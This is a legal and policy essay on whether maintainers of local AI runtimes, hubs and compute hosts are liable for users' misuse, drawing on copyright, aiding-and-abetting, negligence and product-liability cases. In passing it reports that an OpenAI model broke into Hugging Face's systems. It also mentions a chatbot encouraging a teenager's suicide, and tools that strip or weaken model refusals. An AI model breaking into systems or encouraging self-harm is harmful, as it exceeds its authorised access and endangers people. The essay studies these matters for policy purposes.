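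In *Sony v. Universal*, studios sued Sony over the Betamax, a recorder people used to copy television programmes at home. A lower court held Sony liable after finding that the recorder's main or most conspicuous use was infringement. The Supreme Court reversed because recording a programme to watch later was lawful, which made the machine "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The test depends on what a product can do, so a general-purpose runtime for image models would pass easily, even if many of its users copied cartoon characters.

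The companies in *Grokster* distributed software that let people copy files from one another's computers. The software had lawful uses, but the companies had promoted it as a way to infringe. Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion in *Cox* lists the evidence against them: they advertised to users of earlier infringing services, didn't filter out infringing files, and made more money the more people used the software. The *Grokster* court held that a jury could find them liable for inducement, which means actively encouraging infringement through specific acts. It added that failing to prevent infringement could not be enough by itself. Maintainers who decide against a filter therefore aren't liable for inducement on that basis alone, but a plaintiff could use the decision to support other evidence that they meant to encourage infringement.

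The question in *Cox* was whether more specific knowledge would change the result. Over roughly two years, a company working for music publishers and record labels sent Cox, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection used for infringement. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion, or about $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

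The Supreme Court threw out the finding of liability in March 2026. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended its service to be used to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider induced infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve a connection after repeated notices of infringement does not prove either.

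Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but thought the new rule was too generous. Sotomayor pointed out that a provider could now knowingly sell a connection to a company whose website contains only pirated material. She would have asked whether Cox aided and abetted its subscribers. She thought it had not, because a notice identified a connection but not the person using it, who could be anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

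According to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the majority also seemingly rejected an older test under which a company could be liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) expects copyright owners will generally find it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' infringement. Runtime maintainers should be at least as hard to hold liable, because they get no notices about particular users and have no connection to cut off.

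A copyright owner can also claim vicarious liability, which requires that the defendant profit directly from the infringement and be able to supervise the infringer. *Cox* did not change this rule. An appeals court had already rejected the vicarious claim against Cox because Cox gained no direct financial benefit from the copying. llama.cpp's maintainers can't supervise people who run it on their own computers. Ollama can supervise its cloud customers to some extent, but an ordinary subscription fee probably isn't a direct profit from infringement.

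### Aiding and abetting other wrongs

The copyright rules don't govern liability for fraud or fake nudes, but a victim of either could argue that the maintainers aided and abetted the user.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* arose from an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal law that covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to certain acts of terrorism. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that their algorithms recommended its posts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated ISIS like any other user and nothing suggested that they had meant to help with the attack. The court also explained that a plaintiff with weak evidence of either knowledge or assistance needs stronger evidence of the other.

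In *Smith & Wesson*, Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, arguing that they had aided dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. The U.S. Supreme Court had little doubt that such sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it, but unanimously rejected the claim. Each of Mexico's arguments resembles one a victim might make about a runtime.

| Mexico's argument | The court's answer | A similar complaint about a runtime |
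|---|---|---|
| The manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew to be dishonest | Mexico didn't identify the dealers, and the manufacturers sold through distributors | The maintainers keep publishing software that they know criminals download |
| They didn't restrict or monitor the dealers' sales | Failing to stop someone else's crime rarely counts as aiding it | The maintainers don't filter prompts or keep logs |
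| They made guns that appealed to cartels, with removable serial numbers | Many law-abiding people also like those guns, and not improving the serial numbers isn't joining in a crime | The program runs uncensored models and doesn't watermark its output |

The court contrasted this with *Direct Sales*, a 1943 case in which a mail-order pharmacy was guilty of helping a doctor distribute morphine illegally. The pharmacy had gone well beyond treating him like any other customer. It sold him 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, which by weight was at least 300 times what the average doctor needed. It also gave him special discounts, used high-pressure sales methods, and carried on after the authorities warned it that doctors like him were using it as a source.

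The gun case may not protect maintainers of AI tools. Most of Mexico's original claims were for negligence, and a federal law that protects only the gun industry barred them unless Mexico could show that the manufacturers had broken the law themselves, so the court decided the case on aiding and abetting. Congress has passed no such law for AI tools, so a victim who can't prove that a maintainer meant to help an abuser could still sue for negligence. State courts may also define aiding and abetting more broadly when they apply their own law.

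### Could a maintainer be negligent?

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues that negligence should be the main basis for holding developers liable for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to these developers now. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. To win a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

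The duty of care is the first problem. People generally have to take care not to create risks of physical injury, but the duty not to cause financial loss or emotional distress is much narrower. In Ramakrishnan's example, a badly made AI sales agent defrauds a customer, who may have no claim against the agent's careless developer. The same limit applies to much of the misuse of local models. A phishing victim who loses their savings has suffered only a financial loss, and the main injury from a fake nude is often emotional distress.

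Ramakrishnan would partly fill the gap by requiring developers to take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person took them. This would do little about misuse of a runtime, because its maintainers release neither the model nor the agent, and the person who types the prompt can already commit the crime. Courts are also reluctant to make people responsible for controlling strangers. A victim could reply that the maintainer created the risk by publishing the software, but would still have to explain what the maintainer should have done differently.

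In deciding what counts as reasonable care, American courts often refer to a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose that adding a safe address to Ollama's Docker command would prevent one break-in, costing the victim $50,000, for every 10,000 installations. The change would be worth $5 per installation and would cost almost nothing, so it would be hard to justify leaving it out.

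The calculation for a prompt filter is much less clear. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a guard model such as PolyGuard would wrongly block about 91,000 of every million prompts and correctly block about 900. If each wrong block costs a user 10 cents' worth of time, and nine out of ten people who are correctly blocked use another tool, the filter would cost users about $9,100 and prevent about 90 harmful uses. It would be worthwhile only if those uses would have caused more than about $100 of harm each, on average. One successful fraud can cost far more than that, but many harmful prompts lead to no loss, and nobody has measured the average.

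Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter forms of liability partly because negligence can take into account a technology's benefits to people other than its developer. This argument applies well to free runtimes. A volunteer who maintains one earns nothing from a housing charity's chatbot or a doctor's private note-taking program, and might stop publishing if liable for every misuse even after taking care to prevent it.

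### Proving that the tool caused the harm

A victim usually has to show that the harm would probably not have happened if the maintainer had taken more care. If the abuser would probably have switched to a fork or another program to avoid a filter, the lack of a filter didn't cause the harm in the legal sense. The victim also has to prove which program the abuser used, and the resulting picture or email may contain no trace of it.

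Even if the victim can prove both, the maintainer can argue that the user's deliberate crime broke the chain of responsibility. That argument tends to fail when the risk of that crime is what made the maintainer's conduct careless. For example, a maintainer who ships a server that anyone on the internet can control should expect a stranger to take control of it. Negligence law therefore covers security defects much more readily than misuse by the program's own user. But if the intruder only steals a company's customer files, the company may still have trouble recovering its loss because it is purely financial.

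Ramakrishnan also proposes that when a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, a jury should be allowed to infer, without further evidence, that its developer was careless. If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to kill himself, for example, his family would not have to find out how the company trained the model. It would be unfair to apply this rule to a runtime's maintainers without more evidence, because the fault could lie in the weights, the chat template, the quantization or the runtime. The family's lawyers could first run the same weights with a different runtime. If only one runtime produced the dangerous answers, it would be much more reasonable to infer that its maintainers were careless.

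Liability could also discourage useful testing. Ramakrishnan warns that developers may avoid investigating risks if their findings could later help someone sue them. Quantizer maintainers face the same problem, because a published test showing that a 3-bit format weakens refusals would be evidence that they knew about the danger. Courts could reduce the problem by giving maintainers credit for warning users about what they found.

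Ramakrishnan cites twelve early tort suits over foundation models: nine against OpenAI, two against Character Technologies and one against xAI. None is against the maintainers of an inference tool. The list isn't exhaustive, so such a suit may exist, but there appears to be no reported decision on one.

### Is a free program a product?

Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it wasn't careless. The EU has decided that software is a product, but according to Ramakrishnan, no US state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

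Even if the software is a product, strict liability applies mainly to businesses that sell or distribute goods, so Ramakrishnan expects that it won't cover many open-source releases. A volunteer who gives away a runtime is probably exempt. Ollama Inc. has a weaker argument for exemption, because its free program attracts customers to a paid service, and a business can be liable for a product it gives away as a promotion.

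A victim would then have to prove a defect. In many states, a claim about bad design requires evidence that a safer design was practical. That is easy to show when a program fails to check a number in a model file, but much harder when an image program lacks a filter, because the maintainers can point to the filter's false alarms and to how easily users can remove it. A company that supplies a sound component generally isn't liable for the finished product unless it played a substantial part in building the component into it. That rule would help vLLM's maintainers if a recruitment company built an unsafe program around their code, but not if the defect was in vLLM itself.

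### Why the licence doesn't bind a stranger

The MIT licence's disclaimer may defeat a claim by a charity that installs llama.cpp and loses its records, but not a claim by a tenant hurt by the charity's chatbot. Since *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 New York case about a car with a defective wheel, American courts have come to let an injured person sue a careless manufacturer without a contract. A contract between the manufacturer and someone else can't take that right away.

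The documents that come with the software can still help the maintainers. If llama.cpp's security policy warns against exposing the server to untrusted networks and a charity does so anyway, the warning is evidence that the maintainers took some care and that the charity didn't. A warning does less to protect the subject of a fake nude, because the person reading it is the abuser. Some companies' terms also require users to reimburse them for claims resulting from misuse, but this helps little if the user is anonymous or has no money.

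### The acquittal of Winny's developer

The best-known criminal case against an individual toolmaker comes from Japan. Isamu Kaneko, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, released a free file-sharing program called Winny in 2002. After two users were caught sharing films and games, police arrested him in 2004 for aiding copyright infringement. A court in Kyoto fined him ¥1.5 million in 2006. An appeals court in Osaka acquitted him in 2009, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in December 2011.

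The Osaka court thought that a developer should be guilty only if he had encouraged people to use the program mainly for infringement. The Supreme Court found that too lenient. It held that a developer can also be guilty in either of two situations:

- He knows that a specific infringement is about to happen and accepts this when he provides the software.
- It is highly likely that more than an exceptional few of the people who obtain the software will use it to infringe, and he recognises and accepts this.

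The court thought Winny carried such a high likelihood of infringement. But it wasn't satisfied that Kaneko had recognised and accepted this, partly because he had repeatedly told users not to share files illegally. One judge dissented.

The second rule goes further than *Cox*, because a developer could be guilty without encouraging misuse if it was common enough and he accepted it. There is no evidence that misuse makes up a large share of llama.cpp use. The maintainers of a face-swapping program could be at greater legal risk, and their public statements would matter a great deal, since the Japanese court gave weight to Kaneko's warnings.

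### Do Bitcoin developers owe duties to owners?

The English case *Tulip Trading v. van der Laan* concerned whether open-source developers could owe a duty to change their code. Tulip Trading, a company linked to the Australian computer scientist Craig Wright, said hackers had left it without the keys to bitcoin worth billions of dollars. It sued developers of several Bitcoin networks, arguing that they had a duty to write a software patch to restore its access.

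The High Court stopped the claim in 2022, but in 2023 the Court of Appeal allowed it to go to trial. The appeal judges thought it arguable that the developers controlled the software and that owners had in effect entrusted property to them, but they didn't decide whether the developers owed such a duty. Tulip dropped the claim before trial in 2024, after the High Court had rejected, in another case, Wright's long-standing assertion that he invented Bitcoin.

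Even if Tulip had won, the Bitcoin developers would have owed a duty to people whose property depended on the network, not to strangers harmed by its users. llama.cpp's maintainers also have less control than Tulip said those developers had, since anyone can keep running an old version or switch to a fork without others' agreement. The argument might fit better where a company controls automatic updates and knows that users have no other practical way to get a security fix.

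### The Tornado Cash prosecution

Roman Storm co-founded Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily trace who paid whom. Criminals, including North Korean hackers, used it to conceal over $1 billion, according to *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

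In August 2025, a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business but couldn't agree on the charges most closely tied to users' crimes, which were conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) explains that the trial raised the question of whether developers of privacy software can be criminally liable for what others do with it. The verdict left much of that question open because the jury didn't resolve those two charges.

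The conviction may not stand either, because Storm has asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him, arguing that the prosecution's evidence was legally insufficient. The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid* reports that she heard arguments in April 2026 and signalled that she might not decide soon. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that in August she moved the retrial on the two undecided charges from October 2026 to 26 April 2027 because his request for acquittal was still pending. Those charges carry a maximum of 40 years in prison. The DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group, puts the maximum for the existing conviction at five years.

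Inner City Press (2026) reports that prosecutors in this case called *Cox* "inapposite", arguing that Storm's conduct was nothing like Cox's. They accuse him of helping to run and profit from a service, not just of writing code. That distinction would matter for AI tools, because someone who only publishes a runtime has no continuing part in what users do, whereas Ollama processes every prompt its cloud customers send. Money transmission also has its own licensing law, and the US has no equivalent licence for running AI models.

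### Is publishing code protected speech?

American maintainers also have a free-speech defence under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to publish encryption programs online despite export controls. A federal appeals court held that source code can be protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

First Amendment protection for code is limited because code also makes computers do things. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against a website that published a program for unlocking DVDs. The order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed, so the court applied a less demanding test than it would to a ban on an opinion. Storm also argued that the First Amendment protected his work, but Judge Failla refused to dismiss the charges before trial.

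A law against publishing llama.cpp's source code would face a serious First Amendment challenge, particularly if it also stopped researchers from discussing how the program works. The free-speech defence is weaker against a claim that a server's default settings let intruders in, because that claim is about how the program functions. It offers little protection to someone who knowingly helps a particular criminal. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), an appeals court let a suit proceed against the publisher of a murder manual after the publisher conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it had intended to help criminals.

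### Three invented maintainers

Mara publishes a general runtime with ordinary documentation. She has read that people use programs like hers for phishing and fake nudes, but doesn't know of any particular case. Her position is close to the ordinary merchant's in *Smith & Wesson*, who isn't liable just because some customers will misuse the goods. *Cox* protects her from most copyright claims because the program has many lawful uses and she hasn't encouraged unlawful ones. A negligence claim over a user's misuse would probably fail on duty or causation. She faces more legal risk if she knows about a security hole and leaves it open, especially if it could lead to physical injury.

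Tom publishes the same kind of program. A woman writes to him with evidence that a named user is selling fake nudes of her and other women. That user then asks Tom to make face-swapping faster, and Tom writes him a custom patch and helps him install it. Because Tom knows who the abuser is and what he is doing, and gives him help that other users don't get, his case looks much more like *Direct Sales* than *Taamneh*. A court could well find that he aided the abuse. Section 230 might still give him a defence to a civil claim, though writing the patch could count as contributing to the unlawful pictures.

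If Tom ignored the user's request and kept publishing new versions for everyone, he would probably not be liable, even though the abuser could download them too. A public bug fix that the abuser had asked for would be harder to judge. A fix that every user needs is ordinary maintenance, but one that only helps people remove clothes from photographs would be hard to explain.

Ines advertises her runtime as the best way to write scam emails that hosted services refuse to write. Her code may be identical to Mara's, and it has just as many lawful uses, but under *Grokster* those uses wouldn't protect someone who promoted copyright infringement in the same way. For fraud, the advertisement is strong evidence that she wanted users to succeed. A victim would still have to prove that someone used her program to defraud them and that her encouragement or help contributed. Deleting the advertisement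 after the fraud wouldn't undo her liability. If Ines's runtime is a fork of Mara's, Mara isn't liable for the advertisement merely because her licence let Ines use the code.

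## Which point in the chain is best placed to prevent harm?

Courts decide who pays after someone has been hurt, but preventing the harm requires someone to act earlier. The person most to blame is often the least willing to do so. A man who makes fake nudes of his neighbour could stop without burdening anyone else, but he doesn't want to. Others in the chain may be more willing, but they differ in what they know and what they can stop.

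| Actor | What they know | What they can stop | Cost to them | Ways round it | Burden on lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The training data and the model's abilities | Abilities they leave out, but nothing after release | High | Further training or another model | Everyone loses the ability |
| Model hub | Files, descriptions and complaints | Future downloads of a particular file | Moderate | Another hub or private sharing | Small if it removes only models made for abuse |
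| Runtime maintainer | Their own code and default settings | Defects, unsafe defaults and some casual misuse | Low for defaults, higher for filters | Easy for filters, but few people want to undo security fixes | Small for defaults, large for filters |
| Compute host | Who pays, and any complaints | A customer's access to rented machines | Moderate | Another host or a home computer | Loss of privacy if it inspects customers' work |
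| Deployer | The service's purpose, and users' prompts if it logs them | Harmful answers from its own service | Moderate, but heavy for a small charity | Another service | Limited to its own users |
| User | Their own intentions | Their own misuse | Almost nothing | Not applicable | None |

No actor is best placed on every measure, so the answer depends on the harm. Only the maintainers can fix a flaw like Bleeding Llama for everyone at once. A housing charity is best placed to stop its chatbot from giving tenants bad advice, because it knows what the chatbot is for and the tenants can't change the software on its server. If someone uploads a LoRA for making fake nude images of people, the hub that hosts it can read the description and remove the file without affecting other models.

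When someone writes scam emails on a laptop with an ordinary model, only the user is well placed to prevent it. The developer could make the model worse at persuasive writing, but that would also make it less useful to honest businesses.

### What the Partnership on AI recommends

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit group that brings together companies, academics and civil society organisations. In April 2024 it held a workshop with GitHub on who should reduce the risks of open-weight models. Its paper *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* sets out 15 measures from that work and names a primary actor for each, sometimes with a secondary actor in support. The table shows how often each actor appears.

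| Actor | Primary | Secondary | Examples of what they should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers (developers) | 12 | 0 | Filter training data, test for misuse, release models in stages |
| Application developers | 6 | 1 | Add filters that suit the product, monitor its use |
| Model hosting services | 5 | 1 | Review reported models, enforce their terms |
| Model adapters | 1 | 7 | Add safety measures for a particular use, preserve the provider's safeguards |

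Runtime maintainers aren't among the four actors, though people who quantize models come closer to being included. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* has a category of "model adapters & optimizers" for those who make open models work on different kinds of hardware. This covers someone who publishes a 4-bit copy for laptops, and perhaps the maintainers of the quantization tool too. A chart in the guidance also has a row for suppliers of tools that manage and evaluate models, but its examples are leaderboards and auditors, and none of the 15 measures lists these suppliers as an actor.

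The omission probably doesn't mean that the group thinks runtime maintainers owe nothing. The group notes that whoever runs a model can watermark its output, but that users of open models can run them without the watermark. It also warns that no one may take responsibility when so many actors are involved, and runtimes are a good example.

A company such as Ollama would have duties under this scheme for its other activities. Its catalogue makes it a hosting service, which should review reported models and act against people who break its rules. Hosting services that also run models online should monitor how customers use those models. The Partnership on AI accepts that such monitoring may not be feasible when people download a model and run it themselves.

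### Rules for people who modify models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines what governments should do about people who change someone else's model. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model, whether by altering its weights or by adding software around it. The paper does not cover people who use a model as it is.

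A publisher of quantized models fits this definition because quantization alters the weights. A plain runtime doesn't, since it runs whatever weights the user supplies. But the paper's examples of modifications include prompts that steer a model's behaviour, so maintainers who add a default system prompt might count as downstream developers. That would be an odd result if the prompt were only there to make the model refuse requests for help with fraud.

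Williams and colleagues compare three approaches:

- Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by making them test a modified model for dangerous abilities. But there are a great many of them, from hobbyists to multinationals, and some know too little about the original model to judge the risks.
- Governments could make the original developers guard against harmful modifications. These companies usually have more money and expertise, but they can't foresee every change, and they might respond by forbidding useful ones.
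- Governments could pass no new rules and instead publish voluntary guidance or clarify how existing liability law applies. This would burden developers least, but might not reduce the risks enough.

The paper recommends starting with voluntary guidance for everyone and including downstream risks in any rules for the original developers. It recommends that governments regulate downstream developers directly only if those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Hardly any publisher of quantized models would meet that condition, but someone who removed the refusals from one of the most capable open-weight models might.

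There is little evidence for going further. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a downstream developer had caused concrete harm, possibly because it is hard to trace harm back to a modification. The objection that upstream developers can't foresee every change is weak for quantization, because they know to expect it.

### Should whoever runs a model answer for it?

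*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, proposes a simpler rule. Whoever deploys a model would be responsible for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves, even if they had been careful. Google would be responsible if it ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own hardware, but Anthropic would be responsible if it ran Claude on Google's hardware. A private person who ran DeepSeek at home would also be responsible.

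The rule would apply to crimes as well as claims for compensation. Where a crime depends on intent, a court would ask whether the AI had intended the act. Several commenters objected. One pointed out that the owner of a dog that bites someone may have to pay the medical bills, but the law doesn't treat the owner as having bitten the victim on purpose. Another expected individuals to set up companies just to shield themselves from prosecution. The post's author replied that legislators could be more lenient with individuals.

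One commenter gave a good reason for dropping the fault requirement. If a company has to pay for harm whether or not it knew of the risk, it gains nothing by avoiding tests that might reveal the risk.

Under this rule, maintainers and compute hosts would be liable only if they deployed a model themselves. That would work reasonably well for deliberate misuse, because the user is already to blame, though anonymous users would still be just as hard to find. It would work badly for defects. The post argues that responsibility should fall on the party most capable of preventing the harm. If a bug in vLLM mixed up two tenants' conversations, the charity running the chatbot would have to pay, even though vLLM's maintainers were far better able to prevent it. The charity could switch to another tool, but it probably couldn't tell which one was safer.

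### What hubs have started to do

Hubs have an advantage over runtimes because their checks run on their own servers, where users can't delete them. One review of a file also covers everyone who might download it later. *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, completed in January 2024, therefore considers hubs a useful point for regulators to work through. It studied Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, and found that they relied on restrictive licences, limits on access, automated checks and public consultation about their rules. Many of the safety systems the platforms encouraged were badly flawed.

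GitHub matters to maintainers because it hosts the code of most open-source AI tools. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) announced a rule against projects designed for, or encouraging, the creation of non-consensual intimate images or disinformation. The company compared the rule to its malware policy, under which it removes actively harmful projects but allows code that security researchers share. The rule took effect after a consultation that closed on 20 May 2024.

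In the consultation discussion under GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, a user asked whether GitHub would ban Stable Diffusion and tools that work with it, including ComfyUI. The user objected that exempting general-purpose tools would make the rule largely ineffective, because people commonly use them to make deepfakes. A GitHub employee answered that the rule would not affect general-purpose tools, and that GitHub would also generally allow uncensored models, and code for removing a model's refusals, when people shared them for research. GitHub answered the objection by saying the rule would still make tools set up for abuse much harder for a mass audience to get.

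The current rule also covers child sexual abuse material and terrorist propaganda. GitHub decides whether a project breaks it by looking at the project's configuration, marketing, documentation and links, and at the support its maintainers give, all of which the maintainers control.

DeepFaceLab is a popular face-swapping program. Its developer complained that GitHub was about to remove the project because it linked to MrDeepFakes, a site known for non-consensual pornography. He protested that the links led only to the site's forum. GitHub replied that it wanted him to keep the project public with a few changes. Removing the links would make it harder for beginners to find help from people who make abusive videos, but it would not change how the program works.

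### Hugging Face and the Australian regulator

Hugging Face changed its terms of service under pressure from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, according to a November 2025 announcement (Medianet, 2025). eSafety had found that Australians were downloading models from hubs and using them to make sexual images of children, including real children and survivors of abuse. The new terms require all account holders to take steps to minimise the risk that people will use their uploaded models to make child abuse or pro-terror material.

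If Hugging Face learns that someone has broken these terms, it must enforce them, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't. The regulator compared hubs to app stores and called them the "gatekeepers" of powerful models, a word it didn't use for runtimes.

It is less clear which uploads the new terms cover. eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) refers only to users who upload "powerful models", while the original announcement covered every account holder. Under the broader version, a hobbyist who uploads a 4-bit copy of an image model must reduce its risks, even though the EU's AI Act would almost certainly not treat the hobbyist as the model's provider. No published figures seem to show how many models Hugging Face has removed under the new terms. MLex reports that the European Commission has also been examining claims that Hugging Face makes it easier to get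 tools for such images.

Removing a file from a hub doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and after Civitai banned models of real people, users moved thousands of them to Hugging Face. A hub also can't do much about general models without removing them for everyone. But a hub that removes a model made to undress people in photos inconveniences hardly anyone with a lawful purpose, whereas a prompt filter in a runtime affects every user.

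### California's duty for hosting platforms

California will regulate hubs directly from 1 January 2027. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) reproduces the law, dated 13 October 2025, which bars any "GenAI hosting platform" from knowingly offering a generative AI system that fails to put the required hidden labels in its output. The penalty is $5,000 per violation.

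SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026, changed the labelling requirements. Under the text that CalMatters (2026) reproduces, labels must appear in images, video and audio, where technically feasible, and give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The labelling duty previously applied only to providers of systems with more than a million monthly users. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California.

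The law is aimed at hubs, but they may depend on runtimes to comply. A weights file can't contain the creation time of an image that hasn't been generated yet, so the software that runs the model has to write at least part of the label. If ComfyUI wrote these labels by default, a hub could more easily argue that the image models it offers comply. If no runtime wrote them, the hub might have to argue that a weights file alone isn't a "system".

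The definition of a hosting platform covers any website "or application" from which Californians can download a generative AI system's source code or model weights, so it seems to include a program with a built-in model catalogue. The labels don't apply to text, so the definition would affect a tool that downloads image models much more than one that downloads chat models.

### Is honest documentation enough?

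Even if hubs and developers did everything they could, people would disagree about what maintainers should still do. Some think maintainers should describe their tools honestly and that whoever misuses a tool should answer for the result. Several commenters on GitHub's rule took roughly this view. One asked whether society should ban kitchen knives because people kill with them, and another wanted GitHub to target the finished images instead of the tools. DeepFaceLab's developer added that driving such projects underground would leave researchers with nothing to train deepfake detectors on.

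GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs defended a narrower version of this argument in June 2026. A draft of SB 1000 would have made developers revoke the licences of users who broke its labelling rules. GitHub argued that this conflicted with open-source licences, which are meant to be irrevocable, and that documenting good practice for users was enough. Kühn (2026) replied in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* that the companies had misrepresented how such licences work, and that the AI systems weren't free software.

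The final law requires more than documentation, but it doesn't require providers to monitor anyone. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the provider's system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. If the licensee doesn't then report that it has fixed or stopped using the system, the provider must tell the state's attorney general.

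No major runtime project appears to have said that it owes only honest documentation. llama.cpp, vLLM and Ollama all go further by promising to deal with at least some security flaws. Honest documentation would also be a more demanding standard than it sounds. Ollama fell short of it when its release notes left out the fix for Bleeding Llama.

The position works best for a project that publishes only an engine, because its main argument is that maintainers neither choose the models nor know what they do. That isn't true of a company that also distributes models. Ollama's staff decide what goes into its catalogue, and Comfy Org repackaged the video model Wan 2.2 for its own program. Such companies can read a model's description, test the model and remove it from the catalogue, as a hub can. This is a reason to expect them to take more care over the catalogue, but it isn't a reason to expect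 them to screen what people type at home.

### Secure defaults and optional safeguards

A middle position is that maintainers should make the ordinary installation secure and offer optional safeguards. Nobody clearly defends all of this as a duty of runtime maintainers, though different people support parts of it. The security company Oligo wanted Ollama to separate its management functions from its chat functions. Sokhansanj proposed an optional layer of limits and logs for local AI. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to provide secure defaults, but not filters.

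Optional safeguards don't protect a neighbour depicted in a fake nude, and volunteer maintainers can object that even optional features take time to maintain. But if the maintainers don't connect their runtime to guard models, every charity that wants to use one has to pay someone to connect it.

### Should maintainers act as gatekeepers?

Miotti and Wasil (2024) come closest to a full gatekeeper position in *Combatting deepfakes*. They work for Control AI, which campaigns for strict regulation of AI. They argue that punishing users alone can't work, because the supply chain for deepfakes begins with a few suppliers and ends with billions of possible users. In their view, model developers, model providers and compute providers should all be liable for negligence if they don't take reasonable steps to prevent deepfakes.

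For providers, those steps could include verifying users' accounts, monitoring users' activity and offering models only through an online interface that the provider can shut off. Miotti and Wasil treat DeepFaceLab as a provider and criticise it because people can download its tools and use them unobserved. They compare their proposal to rules requiring banks to check customers' identities, and to navigation chips that stop working above a certain speed to prevent their use in missiles.

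They also cite a 2023 case in which Civitai lost access to computing services after concerns about child sexual material. The case supports their claim that compute providers have real power over a business that rents machines. But outside researchers, not the compute provider, found the material, and someone with a graphics card at home has no provider that could cut them off.

Their paper deals only with deepfakes, and its example is a dedicated face-swapping tool. Nobody appears to have argued in detail that the maintainers of a general runtime such as llama.cpp should screen every user's prompts. A rule that allowed access only through online interfaces would go further, because it would leave local runtimes with no capable image models to run. It would protect some victims but end private and offline use for everyone else.

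The best argument for making maintainers gatekeepers is that so many people use so few tools. Ollama claims 8.9 million developers a month, and its engine is llama.cpp, so two small teams could change the software on many computers. But the effect of a change depends on whether users want it. To take invented numbers, suppose 80% of some kind of misuse involves one engine, and its maintainers add a filter. If nine out of ten misusers switch to a fork or keep their old copy, the filter prevents 8% of the total misuse. Now suppose 80% of vulnerable servers run the same engine, and nine out of ten of their owners install a security fix. The fix protects 72% of all vulnerable servers.

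Concentration also makes mistakes more widespread. If 8.9 million people each sent ten harmless prompts a day, a filter that wrongly blocked 1% of those prompts would block 890,000 a day. A few companies would also decide what millions of people could write on their own computers.
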